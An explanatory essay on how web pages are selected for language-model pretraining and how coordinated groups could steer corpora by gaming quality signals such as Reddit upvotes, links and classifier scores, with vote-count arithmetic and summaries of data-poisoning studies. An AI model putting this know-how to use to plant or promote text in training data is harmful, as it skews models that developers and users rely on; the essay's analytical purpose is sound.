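# Steering which genuine web text enters language-model pretraining by gaming quality signals

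## How web pages are chosen for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a large language model. The developer runs the model through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting it until it predicts the next token well. Tuning it to follow instructions comes later and takes far less text. The pretraining corpus comes mostly from the public web, but includes only a small part of it. Developers select that part by machine, using quality signals, which are measurable stand-ins for quality such as the votes a link received, the number of sites that link to a domain, or how closely a page resembles a set of good examples.

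People outside the laboratory can influence some of these signals. A group that wanted future models to know a body of true text better, such as the medical literature on a neglected disease, could in principle change those signals without changing the text. Its chances of success depend on the curation pipeline, the steps by which web pages become training data.

### Crawling

Most open pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of web pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, traces its history. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small firms web data that otherwise only a search company could gather. It still had only three employees when Baack studied it. Most of its users were academic researchers until 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a corpus that drew more than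 80% of its tokens from the archive. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used a filtered version of Common Crawl.

Open corpora still depend on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and 100% in two other widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Dolma 3 was used to train Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus in enough detail for a reader to follow a page through every step.

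A page first has to reach Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and each monthly crawl fetches three to five billion. New addresses come from earlier crawls, small exploratory crawls and sitemaps, which are files in which sites list their own pages. The crawler prioritizes pages by a score computed from the links between sites, with extra points for pages it has not fetched for a while. The same score determines how many pages it takes from each site, so the archive holds no complete copy of any site, including Wikipedia. About half of the addresses in each crawl have been fetched before.

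Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to indicate which pages crawlers should skip. By the time of Baack's study, The New York Times and Facebook were using it to keep Common Crawl away from most or all of their pages. An article excluded this way never reaches a quality filter, even if it is true and well written.

### Extraction, rules and duplicates

The crawler stores HTML, which mixes the article with menus, footers and advertisements. Extraction software tries to isolate the main text and discards whatever it classifies as clutter. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much menu text. Models they trained on more carefully extracted text scored higher on standard benchmarks.

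Rule-based filters come next, then the removal of duplicates, then scoring and sampling. For Dolma 3 the developers started from 104 crawls dating from mid-2013 to late 2024:

| Step | What it checks | Share removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw captures | | | 252.6 billion |
| Address filters | Banned words and listed sites | 0.9% of raw pool | |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% of raw pool | |
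| Symbols | Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% of raw pool | |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% of raw pool | |
| Line clean-up | Lines of digits, stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% of raw pool | |
| Language | Estimated probability that the text is English | 2.4% of raw pool | |
| Sentences | Runs of capitals and other odd patterns | 3.7% of raw pool | 38.7 billion |
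| Exact duplicates | Identical text | 67% of remainder | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Heavy overlap in wording | 23% of remainder | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Strings of 500 bytes or more that recur | 14% of remaining text | 9.7 billion |
| Scoring and sampling | Topic and quality score | About two thirds of remainder | 3.15 billion |

How much text a rule removes depends heavily on when it runs. Language filtering appears to remove little in Dolma 3 because it runs late, after other rules have removed most of the pool. *FLUX* (2026) describes another pipeline and a sample from a 2025 crawl. There, language identification runs before the text-quality rules and removes 81% of all tokens. Only 8.8% of the tokens in that sample were left before deduplication.

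All of these rules concern form. Penedo and colleagues compared more than 50 statistics on good and bad web text and kept three new rules. One drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. The other two target duplicated lines and pages made up mostly of very short lines. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens. Carefully written true and false articles would pass such rules at much the same rate. To that extent, survival rates measured on false text also apply to genuine text, meaning text that is true and not written to deceive.

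Technical material is an exception, because it often fails rules that developers tuned on ordinary prose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe *CuraWeb*, a pipeline from the Chinese company Meituan. They found that the usual minimum share of alphabetic characters discards pages full of formulas, so they cut it from 80% to 26%. They also halved the minimum length to 25 words, dropped five other rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. Their version kept 87.3% of documents at this stage, whereas the traditional thresholds would have kept 32.6%, so the same page's chance of passing can differ greatly between competent teams.

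Deduplication varies just as much. The Olmo developers compared documents across all 104 crawls and kept only the most recent of any near copies. Penedo and colleagues tried this for FineWeb, but deduplicating across all 96 of their crawls shrank the corpus to 4 trillion tokens with little gain in model quality. In the 2013 crawl they examined, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed. They settled on deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that Common Crawl captured in 30 monthly crawls may therefore appear 30 times in FineWeb but only once in the Olmo corpus, at least until sampling.

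The Olmo developers cite earlier work in which the number of copies of a text was a weak sign of quality. They discarded that information anyway so that they could later use scores to decide which texts to repeat.

### Scoring and sampling

For the last step in the table, the developers use a quality classifier, a model that scores each document by its similarity to chosen examples. They first sort the pool into 24 topics, then divide each topic into 20 tiers by score, which gives 480 bins. A page is ranked only within its topic, so a gardening page is compared with other gardening pages and not with physics lectures.

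The developers then make two decisions that determine how much of each bin goes into training. They choose the topic proportions by training many tiny models (30 million parameters) on different mixtures and comparing how well they do on test questions. Science and software gained most from this. Within a topic, they set a sampling weight, the average number of times a document enters the training mix, that rises with the document's quality score. In Dolma 3 the weight is zero for the bottom 40% of documents by score and then climbs to a maximum of seven copies for the top tier. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, this weighting did better than keeping only the documents above a cut-off and repeating them all equally, at each of four cut-offs from the top 50% to the top 5%.

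The final pretraining mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty raw captures. Counting repeats, they supply 4.51 trillion tokens, or 76% of the mix. The rest is mainly academic PDFs, code and mathematics. The one-in-eighty figure understates a text's chances of inclusion because many captures are copies of one another. Roughly a quarter of the 12.8 billion distinct texts that passed the rules reached the final mix.

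### Why developers rely on proxies

There is too much of this material for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, and counting three words to four tokens, one person would need some 25,000 years to read the web portion of the Dolma 3 mix. The rule-based stage cost Ettinger and colleagues about $11,300 in rented computing, or one dollar for every 22 million documents. Learned scores take more computing. The FineWeb team's classifier for educational value took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to score 15 trillion tokens, and it left 1.3 trillion in the stricter version of the corpus, FineWeb-Edu. Even that is little computing compared with the training run that the filters are meant to improve.

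The evidence on whether so much filtering is necessary is mixed. Penedo and colleagues found that basic filters clearly helped a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models of 330 million parameters and up eventually did better when trained on an unfiltered pool than on the output of any of five filters. Those experiments made many passes over samples of at most 10 billion tokens. A developer with more text than it has the computing power to train on still has to leave some out. But if the result holds at full scale, well-funded developers will have less reason to filter, and a page's presence in the crawl will matter more than its quality score.

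For now, four families of signal bear on a page's fate:

- Votes act at collection, where a developer may take only pages that users of a forum have endorsed, as OpenAI did for GPT-2 with links from Reddit posts that had at least three points.
- Links act earlier still, by helping the crawler to find a page and by setting its priority.
- The standing of a domain governs how many of its pages the crawler takes, and an entry on a blocklist removes the whole domain at the first filter.
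- Learned scores act near the end, where they decide what to drop and what to repeat.

### Counting expected copies

Because the steps follow one another, their effects multiply. Graf and colleagues used this to estimate how much planted text reaches a corpus: they multiplied the chance that a web page accepts inserted text, the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the chance that it survives the filters. For a page that already exists the first factor falls away, while repeated captures and repeated sampling come in. The bookkeeping is then:

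**expected copies = captures × chance of surviving extraction × chance of passing the filters × sampling weight, net of deduplication**

The two chances describe an outsider's uncertainty. A given filter always gives the same result for the same text, but a page's author seldom knows which filters a developer will use. The inclusion probability is the chance that a document gets into the corpus at all. It depends on the same factors, except that a sampling weight above one adds copies without changing that chance.

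In an example with invented numbers, Common Crawl captures a page once in each of eight monthly crawls. The main text has a 0.9 chance of surviving extraction and a 0.2 chance of passing the filters, and the sampling weight is 2. If the developer deduplicates each crawl separately, all eight captures count, and the expected number of copies is 8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 2.88. If the developer deduplicates across crawls and the page never changed, all eight captures get the same extraction and filtering results and leave at most one document, so the expected number falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36.

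A group engaged in coordinated promotion (acting together to raise the inclusion probability or sampling weight of chosen text) would need a different approach in each case. In the first, doubling the number of captures doubles the expected number of copies. In the second, more captures of the same text add almost nothing, but a better quality score that raised the weight from 2 to 6 would triple the expected number of copies to 1.08.

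*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) provides one small check of the formula against a real corpus. It tracks pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. One 2025 crawl contained 34 captures of these pages. A reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so the formula predicts 34 × 0.03, or about one page, in the released corpus. A search found exactly one, and its timestamp matched the archived capture to the second. This is weak confirmation, since chance could as easily have produced none or two. The 3.0% rate was also measured on machine-generated filler, and the pipeline may keep a much higher share of well-edited genuine text.

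### Open and closed pipelines

The corpora and processing code for Olmo 3 and FineWeb are public, so anyone can rerun the steps described above, see what score the actual filters give a page, and look for that page in the finished corpus.

Many developers who call their models open disclose much less. Penedo and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral published the model weights but not the training data, and said little about how they chose it. Other developers outline how they selected their data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, accompanies an open-weight model with 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data and includes a section on how the company curated its web text.

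The leading closed laboratories disclose the least. OpenAI described its data selection for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in broad terms. For GPT-3, a classifier selected pages resembling Reddit-endorsed links, Wikipedia and books. Baack found no information about GPT-4's training data. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, so their starting set of pages may differ from Common Crawl's. They have the same volume of text to filter as developers who publish their methods, and they also need tests that take little compute, so their filters are probably similar in kind. This is an inference, and it doesn't provide a value to use in the formula for a closed model.

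## When promoting true text becomes manipulation

The formula for expected copies does not account for whether a document is true. A group can therefore change a model's training data without writing anything false, by changing which true documents a pipeline selects or how often it repeats them. Any increase in the chosen documents' share of the data reduces the share of other documents.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) distinguishes this kind of outside influence from control by the developer. Altering a corpus from the inside and retraining the model takes expertise, computing power and access to the whole training infrastructure, while altering public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge.

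Security researchers call deliberate interference with training data "poisoning", but their usual definition doesn't fit the promotion of true text well. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, defines poisoning as manipulating training data to degrade a model's performance in use. A model trained on a slanted selection of true articles may make no more factual errors than it otherwise would.

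Some poisoning attacks work without false data. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues crafted correctly labelled images that made a classifier misjudge one chosen target. They noted that an attacker could leave such images on the web for a data-collecting bot to find. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) shows that reordering ordinary training examples can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. Promoting true text is cruder, since it needs neither crafted data nor access to the training run. But these attacks show that checking every item for errors can miss what the items do together.

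### A hundred true articles

Suppose the web holds 100 true articles on a disputed question, 50 on each side. A pipeline keeps each article with probability 10%, so the corpus should end up with about five from each side. If one side's supporters double the probability for their articles to 20%, the corpus should end up with about ten of their articles and five of the other side's. Their share of the coverage would rise from half to about two thirds, even though a fact-checker would find no error in any of the articles.

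These are averages, and small counts vary a lot. If the pipeline's choices are independent, the promoted side still fails to lead about one time in ten. Without promotion, one side or the other leads by five or more about 13% of the time by chance. A lopsided count on a single question is therefore weak evidence that anyone interfered.

The doubling matters more than the 10%. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed the Dolma 3 filters when the crawler and extraction software had captured their ordinary reader comments. At that rate, the expected counts would be 7.2 and 3.6, still a ratio of two to one.

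People already use true articles selectively to persuade one another. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) studied news links shared by a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users. Some articles from reliable outlets circulated mainly among people who also shared fake news. Those articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives common in misinformation.

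One of them was a Washington Post article with the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true but easy to misread, because when most people are vaccinated, they can account for most deaths even if their risk is much lower. Goel and colleagues write that the claims people build from such pieces "may be less true than the sum of their parts". Their evidence is about human readers, so it supports the logic of the example but doesn't show that a language model would draw the same wrong conclusion.

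### Four ways to change the mix

A group could reach ten against five by promoting existing articles. It would change only the signals around them, for instance by organising votes or links. This is the purest form of steering, because the group writes nothing.

It could also change the wording or layout of its articles, while keeping the facts the same, so that a quality classifier scores them higher. Which changes raise the score depends on how the developer trained the classifier. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of French and English models, compares how four classifiers rank test-like material hidden in a large web collection. It concludes that a classifier's training examples can strongly influence how much of that material gets into a corpus. Restyling is hard to judge from outside because a clearer rewrite may raise both an article's score and its real quality.

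Writing new true text in bulk leaves each article's chance at 10%, but 50 additional articles on one side also bring the expected count to 10 against 5. The new articles have to differ from one another, or deduplication will remove them. In its spam policies for web search, Google prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings when they offer users little value, "no matter how it's created". A page can break that rule even if everything on it is accurate.

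Most research on poisoning is about planting false text. In *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a blog post from the time of the first Llama models, vgel argues that anyone can plant a claim by posting it publicly, since filters look for low quality and not for hostile intent. In a narrower demonstration, vgel added 100 copies of an answer recommending an invented hacking app to about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs, and a small model tuned on them then recommended the app. That was instruction tuning, where each example has far more influence than it would in pretraining.

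Real campaigns can combine these methods. According to the rating firm NewsGuard, the Pravda network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites produces no original content. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. The network thus spreads copies of existing text, some of it false.

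The four methods call for different defences. Fact-checking can catch only false text, and it works poorly on opinions. For example, Graf and colleagues' test text included claims that one car brand was better than another, which a checker could dispute but seldom disprove.

### Training time and answer time

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. The software gives the model text from some of the pages along with the user's question, and the model draws on that text for its reply. A page can affect answers this way as soon as the search engine lists it, but it stops affecting them when it disappears or falls in the rankings. Text meant for pretraining can't affect answers until a new model is trained on it, but its effect can then outlast the page because training has changed the model itself.

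News coverage of the Pravda network shows how easily training data and retrieved data get confused. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a NewsGuard report that in fact describes the infiltration of chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages they look up. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

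Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested that finding with 13 prompts, four chatbots and repeated runs from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those references were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which searches find little reliable material. They see little evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of text for models to absorb.

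Usage of the term "LLM grooming" also varies. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) applies it to the targeting of data voids, which Alyukov and colleagues treat as the rival explanation to grooming.

The audit is good evidence about chatbots with search in April 2025 but weak evidence about pretraining. A model could have learned from the network's text during training without ever citing it, and 13 prompts are too few to rule that out.

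Some actions, such as linking to a page, may help it both in a search engine and in a crawl, but the rules and remedies differ. Google now counts attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search results as spam. That policy applies to Google Search, not to another company's training corpus.

### Five hard cases

The definition describes what a group does, but not when doing so is objectionable. Intent, concealment, payment and the resulting skew are each possible criteria, and they classify familiar cases differently. The table describes a typical version of each case.

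| Case | Aimed at training data? | Concealed? | Paid? | Effect on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans upvote a good essay | Rarely | No | No | More of the essay's viewpoint |
| A university publicises its research | Rarely | No | Yes, through salaries | More of that university's findings |
| A paid campaign promotes accurate articles | Possibly | Often | Yes | More of the client's side |
| A ministry runs an accurate newsroom | Possibly | No | Yes, from public funds | More of what the ministry wants to discuss |
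| Critics block crawlers | No, they want to stay out | No | No | Less of the critics' viewpoint |

The argument for judging manipulation by intent is that lawful, accurate speech can still serve a manipulative plan. The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, but not necessarily false. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group, also points out that the concept covers more than disinformation. Thiele's 2025 typology, as described in Giglietto's research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, rests on the similar argument that manipulative intent is the real problem and inauthenticity is a poor proxy for it, especially on platforms where most people use pseudonyms.

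Intent is hard to observe, however, and a corpus can become slanted without it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, use the term "institutional influence" for the way governments shape training data through the media they control. They found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one open corpus. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect this influence is a by-product of how developers train models, not a direct effort at manipulation, although they fear that states may exploit the route later. The state-scripted news they studied varies in accuracy, so it only partly resembles the ministry newsroom's output. But a newsroom that published only accurate reports could still fill a corpus with its government's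 preferred subjects.

There is a strong argument for treating concealment as what makes promotion manipulative. Votes are useful to a curator because each one represents one person's judgement. If one person casts 500 votes through 500 accounts, the vote count misrepresents how many people endorsed the promoted article, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) study astroturfing, in which organisations stage the appearance of sincere public support, and place it on a continuum between authentic and inauthentic publics.

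That continuum makes it hard to say where manipulation begins. The legal scholar evelyn douek, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), calls coordination and authenticity "matters of degree" and notes that nearly all online content makes some attempt to game the algorithms. Coda Story describes K-pop fans who stream favourite songs en masse and act together to promote their stars. They do this openly, but the streaming numbers reflect organisation as well as taste. Similarly, if a thousand real fans upvote an essay because someone in a group chat told them to, their votes are not a thousand independent judgements. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, find that detection methods have trouble distinguishing legitimate activism from manipulative operations.

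Payment matters because it lets people buy the appearance of popularity. Google treats buying links to improve a ranking as spam but allows paid links for advertising if the site marks them in the page's code, so disclosure largely resolves the problem for Google. Disclosure may not work for pretraining, because extraction removes the page's code, and the mark with it, from the text that a text-only classifier scores. Payment is also too broad a test for manipulation. Universities pay their press officers, and few people would call an accurate press release manipulation. Unpaid enthusiasts can also shift a vote count as much as a paid agency can.

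The argument for judging promotion by skew is that a model learns only from the text, so the promoters' motives and budgets make no difference to it. If critics block crawlers from half of their 50 articles, the expected count is 5 articles from the other side to 2.5 from theirs, the same two-to-one split that promotion produced. Censorship can skew the text of a whole language. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, reports adding special filters for Russian-language text because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. It argues that the remaining text on some topics disproportionately reflects one state-endorsed position.

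If we used a skew test alone, though, we would blame critics for declining to supply free training data. The test would also need a baseline, because promotion can reduce a skew as well as create one. Suppose each side has 50 articles, and a filter keeps 10% of one side's but only 5% of the other's because they contain many formulas. Promotion that doubles the lower rate would bring the expected number kept to five for each side.

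No single test handles all five cases well. The best way to judge a group's conduct is by whether it concealed what it was doing, because hidden duplication deceives the curator even when the text is true. But a skewed corpus matters to people who later rely on the model, however the skew came about. A university press office that works openly may therefore do nothing wrong and still skew the corpus in a way the developer has to correct.

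### Whether there is a neutral selection to depart from

One objection is that every corpus reflects somebody's choices, so an outsider who shifts it only replaces one bias with another. Audits of filters partly support this objection. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares how several pretraining filters treat the same sentences. An advertisement for cannabis sweets went unflagged, while the Dolma filter flagged a sentence of practical health advice that the other filters kept. One annotator objected that removing the advice would deprive people with the condition of useful information. These examples are individual sentences, so they do not measure overall bias, but they show that competent filters disagree about legitimate text.

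The best reply is to give up on neutrality and measure deviation from what the curator meant to select. Some curators write this down. For its classifier, *Gaperon* had a model rate pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. An organised link or vote campaign changes none of those properties, so any place an article gains through one is a deviation. A rewrite that makes the article clearer gives the curator what they asked for. The same standard separates honest editing from imitating whatever the classifier happens to reward.

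The reply has two limits. First, a curator may have a standard for single pages but none for the balance between them. In the 100-article example, all 15 selected articles might be accurate, clear and useful, so the tilt would break no written rule. Developers who choose their mix by test scores, as the Olmo team did for topics, may have no view on how to balance the sides of a disputed question. Second, a curator's aims can be objectionable. If a state built a corpus to exclude dissent, it could measure deviation from that aim, and outsiders who slipped true criticism into the corpus would count as manipulators. Deciding whether interference was wrong therefore takes a separate judgement from detecting it.

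### The argument in four premises

The worry about coordinated promotion depends on four claims. If all four hold, a group could steer what future models learn by promoting only true text, but the practical danger shrinks or disappears if any one of them fails.

1. **Curators rely on public proxies for quality.** Votes and links are open to anyone, and several developers have released their classifiers. The strongest objection is that this reliance may not last, since the results in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* give well-funded developers a reason to filter less.

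2. **Coordinated groups can move these proxies more cheaply than they can create quality.** Casting a vote takes less work than writing a good article. But platforms and search engines look for organised activity, and where a score rewards clear and informative prose, writing well may be the cheapest way to raise it.

3. **Moved proxies change the corpus.** The main objection is attrition. Graf and colleagues describe an outsider's influence as "indirect and probabilistic", and estimate that only 0.13% of attempts to place text in web comments would reach the final corpus. Much of that loss arises because few pages accept comments, an obstacle that existing articles do not face. The estimate also covers a single open pipeline.

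4. **A changed corpus changes the model.** Researchers have begun to test this directly, for instance by removing or adding text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Against it stands the possibility that later training washes the change out. In the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, less than 15% of the effect of planted text survived ordinary instruction tuning.

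## Upvotes as a quality signal

Reddit is a discussion site with thousands of topic forums, called subreddits, where users post links and questions and vote each other's contributions up or down. An item's score, or karma, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and higher-scoring items appear nearer the top of the page. In 2019 OpenAI used this score to choose web pages for training GPT-2.

### The three-karma rule

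OpenAI's researchers wanted a large and varied body of text. Common Crawl was the obvious source, but Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it had serious quality problems, and they cite an earlier team that found many of its documents mostly unintelligible. That team got its best results by keeping only the documents most similar to its model's test. Radford and colleagues did not want to tie their model to particular tasks in advance, and paying people to sort a whole crawl would have cost far too much. They used Reddit users' votes as a filter instead, and collected every outbound link with at least 3 karma.

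The resulting corpus, WebText, began with 45 million links and, after deduplication and cleaning, came to slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The version used for GPT-2 excluded links from after December 2017. It also excluded all Wikipedia pages, because Wikipedia text appears in many other datasets and could have complicated the tests. Three points of karma therefore made a page eligible but did not guarantee its inclusion, and fewer than one link in five became a document.

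Radford and colleagues took karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", not that it was accurate. A correct but dull page about a rare disease could be left out while a popular hoax got in. A group promoting true text would have gained no advantage from its accuracy, but it would also have had no need to disguise anything.

A couple of votes in 2017 could also give a page a much larger share of a training corpus than any single page can have now, because the web portion of the Dolma 3 mix has nearly 400 times as many documents as WebText.

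OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers rebuilt it. OpenWebText and its larger successor, OpenWebText2, also collect pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of three or more. EleutherAI, an open research group, included OpenWebText2 in The Pile, a corpus that many early open models trained on.

### Votes as examples of good text

The influence of votes became less direct with GPT-3. Its classifier's examples of good text included WebText, so a page could benefit from resembling upvoted pages even if nobody had posted it on Reddit.

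The classifier behind the DCLM corpus also depends on Reddit votes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, took the classifier's good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The paper's main text refers to "high-scoring posts" from this forum, but the cut-offs in its appendix are low. A thread qualifies if the question has a score of at least 0, there are at least three comments, and the best answer has a score of at least 5. From each qualifying thread, the team took the answer with the most karma, or the longest one in a tie.

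Anyone exploiting this rule would have had to make their chosen answer outscore the others in its thread. In a quiet thread where the best answer had 4 points, one more vote would have brought it into the pool. In a busy thread, a 40-point answer would have needed 261 more votes to overtake one with 300.

Promoting answers would have achieved little in either case. The classifier learned from 200,000 good examples, 100,000 from OpenHermes and the rest presumably from Reddit. A hundred promoted answers would have made up at most 0.05% of the good examples. They would also have taught the classifier very little about their subject. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a document's score most, including "Question:", "Answer:", "ELI5" (the forum's nickname) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post. These words mark a style of writing that a false explanation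 can have as easily as a true one.

The classifier's training examples are also fixed. Li and colleagues finished the classifier in 2024, so a vote cast on r/ExplainLikeImFive today cannot change it. New votes would matter only if a developer collected fresh examples. Researchers still use the classifier, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes it among current methods for scoring data.

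Upvotes are a doubtful signal of useful training text. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on text selected by different classifiers and averaged each model's results on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the classifier's examples of good text came from OpenWebText2, the model scored 34.7, the lowest of the four choices compared. The mix of OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive scored 41.0. A model trained without classifier filtering scored 38.3 in what appears to be the same setup, so selecting pages that resembled upvoted links was worse than skipping the classifier step.

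That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of votes, because the winning mix also relied on votes for about half its examples and differed from OpenWebText2 in format. But the same paper reports that direct human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training data. If careful raters add little, a curator has less reason to trust upvotes, which may only mean that someone found something funny.

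### A low bar as a target

Most items on Reddit get hardly any votes. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) reports that slightly more than half of all comments have exactly one point, which comes from the commenter, and that 5% have less. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) similarly finds that, in most of the subreddits it covers, scores vary little up to the 70th percentile, and the first big jump comes at the 95th.

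Both findings are about comments, but WebText selected links. If scores on link posts are distributed similarly, most link posts fall just below WebText's threshold, and a post with only its author's point needs two more upvotes to reach it.

The effect of those votes depends on the selection rule. Suppose six true articles have scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 12 and 80, and a group wants to promote the first three. A curator could keep every article with at least 3 points, keep the three highest-scoring articles, or sample articles in proportion to their scores. The table gives the promoted articles' share of the selection under each rule, assuming the group distributes its votes to maximize that share.

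| Curator's rule | No extra votes | 4 extra votes | 400 extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores of 3 or more | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Keep the top three scores | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sample in proportion to score | 5% | 8.7% | 81% |

With the fixed threshold, four votes are exactly enough to bring all three articles up to 3 points. The other 396 have no effect, because an article with 3 points counts the same as one with 300.

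With the ranking, an article has to displace another. Two votes are enough to put one of the 2-point articles above the 3-point article. Gaining a second place takes 22 votes in total, because both promoted articles must then beat the 12-point article, and gaining all three places requires 238. With proportional sampling, each vote slightly raises an article's chance of selection, so a few votes have little effect, but a large number can give the promoted articles most of the sample.

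A low threshold is therefore the easiest for a few friends to exploit and the hardest for a vote farm to dominate. A higher threshold requires more votes for each place, but it also excludes honest material. At 50 points, only one of the six articles would qualify.

Opponents can also exploit a low threshold to exclude articles, because downvotes lower karma. In the example, removing the 3-point article takes one downvote, the 12-point article ten, and the 80-point article 78. So true articles with small audiences are the easiest to remove, and they are also the ones that a few supportive votes would help most.

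Reposting an article gives it more chances to reach the upvote threshold. Radford and colleagues do not specify how they treated a link that several people had posted. If one qualifying post was enough, and each post had an independent 30% chance of reaching the threshold, then five posts would give the article an 83% chance. Real posts of the same link are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. But sharing an article in several subreddits is normal on Reddit, and it would have raised the article's chance of inclusion without any fake votes.

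### How early votes affect later ones

A planted vote may also influence later voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (*Science*, 2013). Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments on a social news site one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The extra downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users voted to correct them.

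Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit itself and published them in 2017 as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. An extra upvote soon after posting raised a post's final score by about 11% on average and made a score of 2,000 or more about 25% more likely. An extra downvote lowered the final score by about 5%.

For comments, the two teams' results conflict. Glenski and Weninger found no positive herding after an upvote, but an extra downvote cut a comment's final score by about 37%. One possible reason is that Reddit uses scores to order comments, so an early downvote makes a comment harder to find as well as less appealing. The two sites' users may also have had different habits. Results from one platform are evidently a poor guide to another, or even to a different kind of item on the same platform.

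These experiments apply to true text more directly than most evidence on manipulation does. Both teams randomly assigned votes to whatever users posted, so the results do not depend on false or specially written material. However, the results are averages over good and bad contributions, so they do not establish that good ones gain more from an early upvote.

Herding probably matters little for a bar as low as 3 karma. A post that would have finished with 2 points gains only a fraction of a point from an 11% increase, and that average is weighted heavily toward the few posts with enormous scores. Near the bar, the planted votes themselves make the difference. Herding could matter more under a ranking or a proportional rule, since it would add genuine votes to an article that was already doing well. A platform can cancel fake votes, but the genuine votes that followed them would be hard to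 undo because the people who cast them broke no rule.

Even without manipulation, a comment's score depends a good deal on when and where in the discussion it was posted. Jaech and colleagues tried to predict which of ten consecutive comments in a thread would score highest. Random guessing was right 15% to 19% of the time, depending on the subreddit. A model that used only timing and position was right 22% to 31% of the time. Adding features of the text and the author's record improved the prediction in four of the six subreddits and made it worse in the other two.

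The author's standing mattered less than one might expect. The participant with the strongest record wrote the top comment in 9.3% of threads on r/AskScience and in at most 3.9% on the other five subreddits. New or obscure users can therefore outrank well-known ones.

A sound article can fall short of the upvote threshold because someone posted it at a bad hour. In that case, two organised votes might correct an accident rather than give the article an unfair advantage. The curator can't tell which they did, because the score is the same either way.

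### The votes that Reddit removes

A group that organises votes also has to keep the platform from removing them. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote on 16 June 2026 that the company revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*, 2026). According to Social Media Today, Reddit gave almost the same figure in July for votes on posts over the previous three months.

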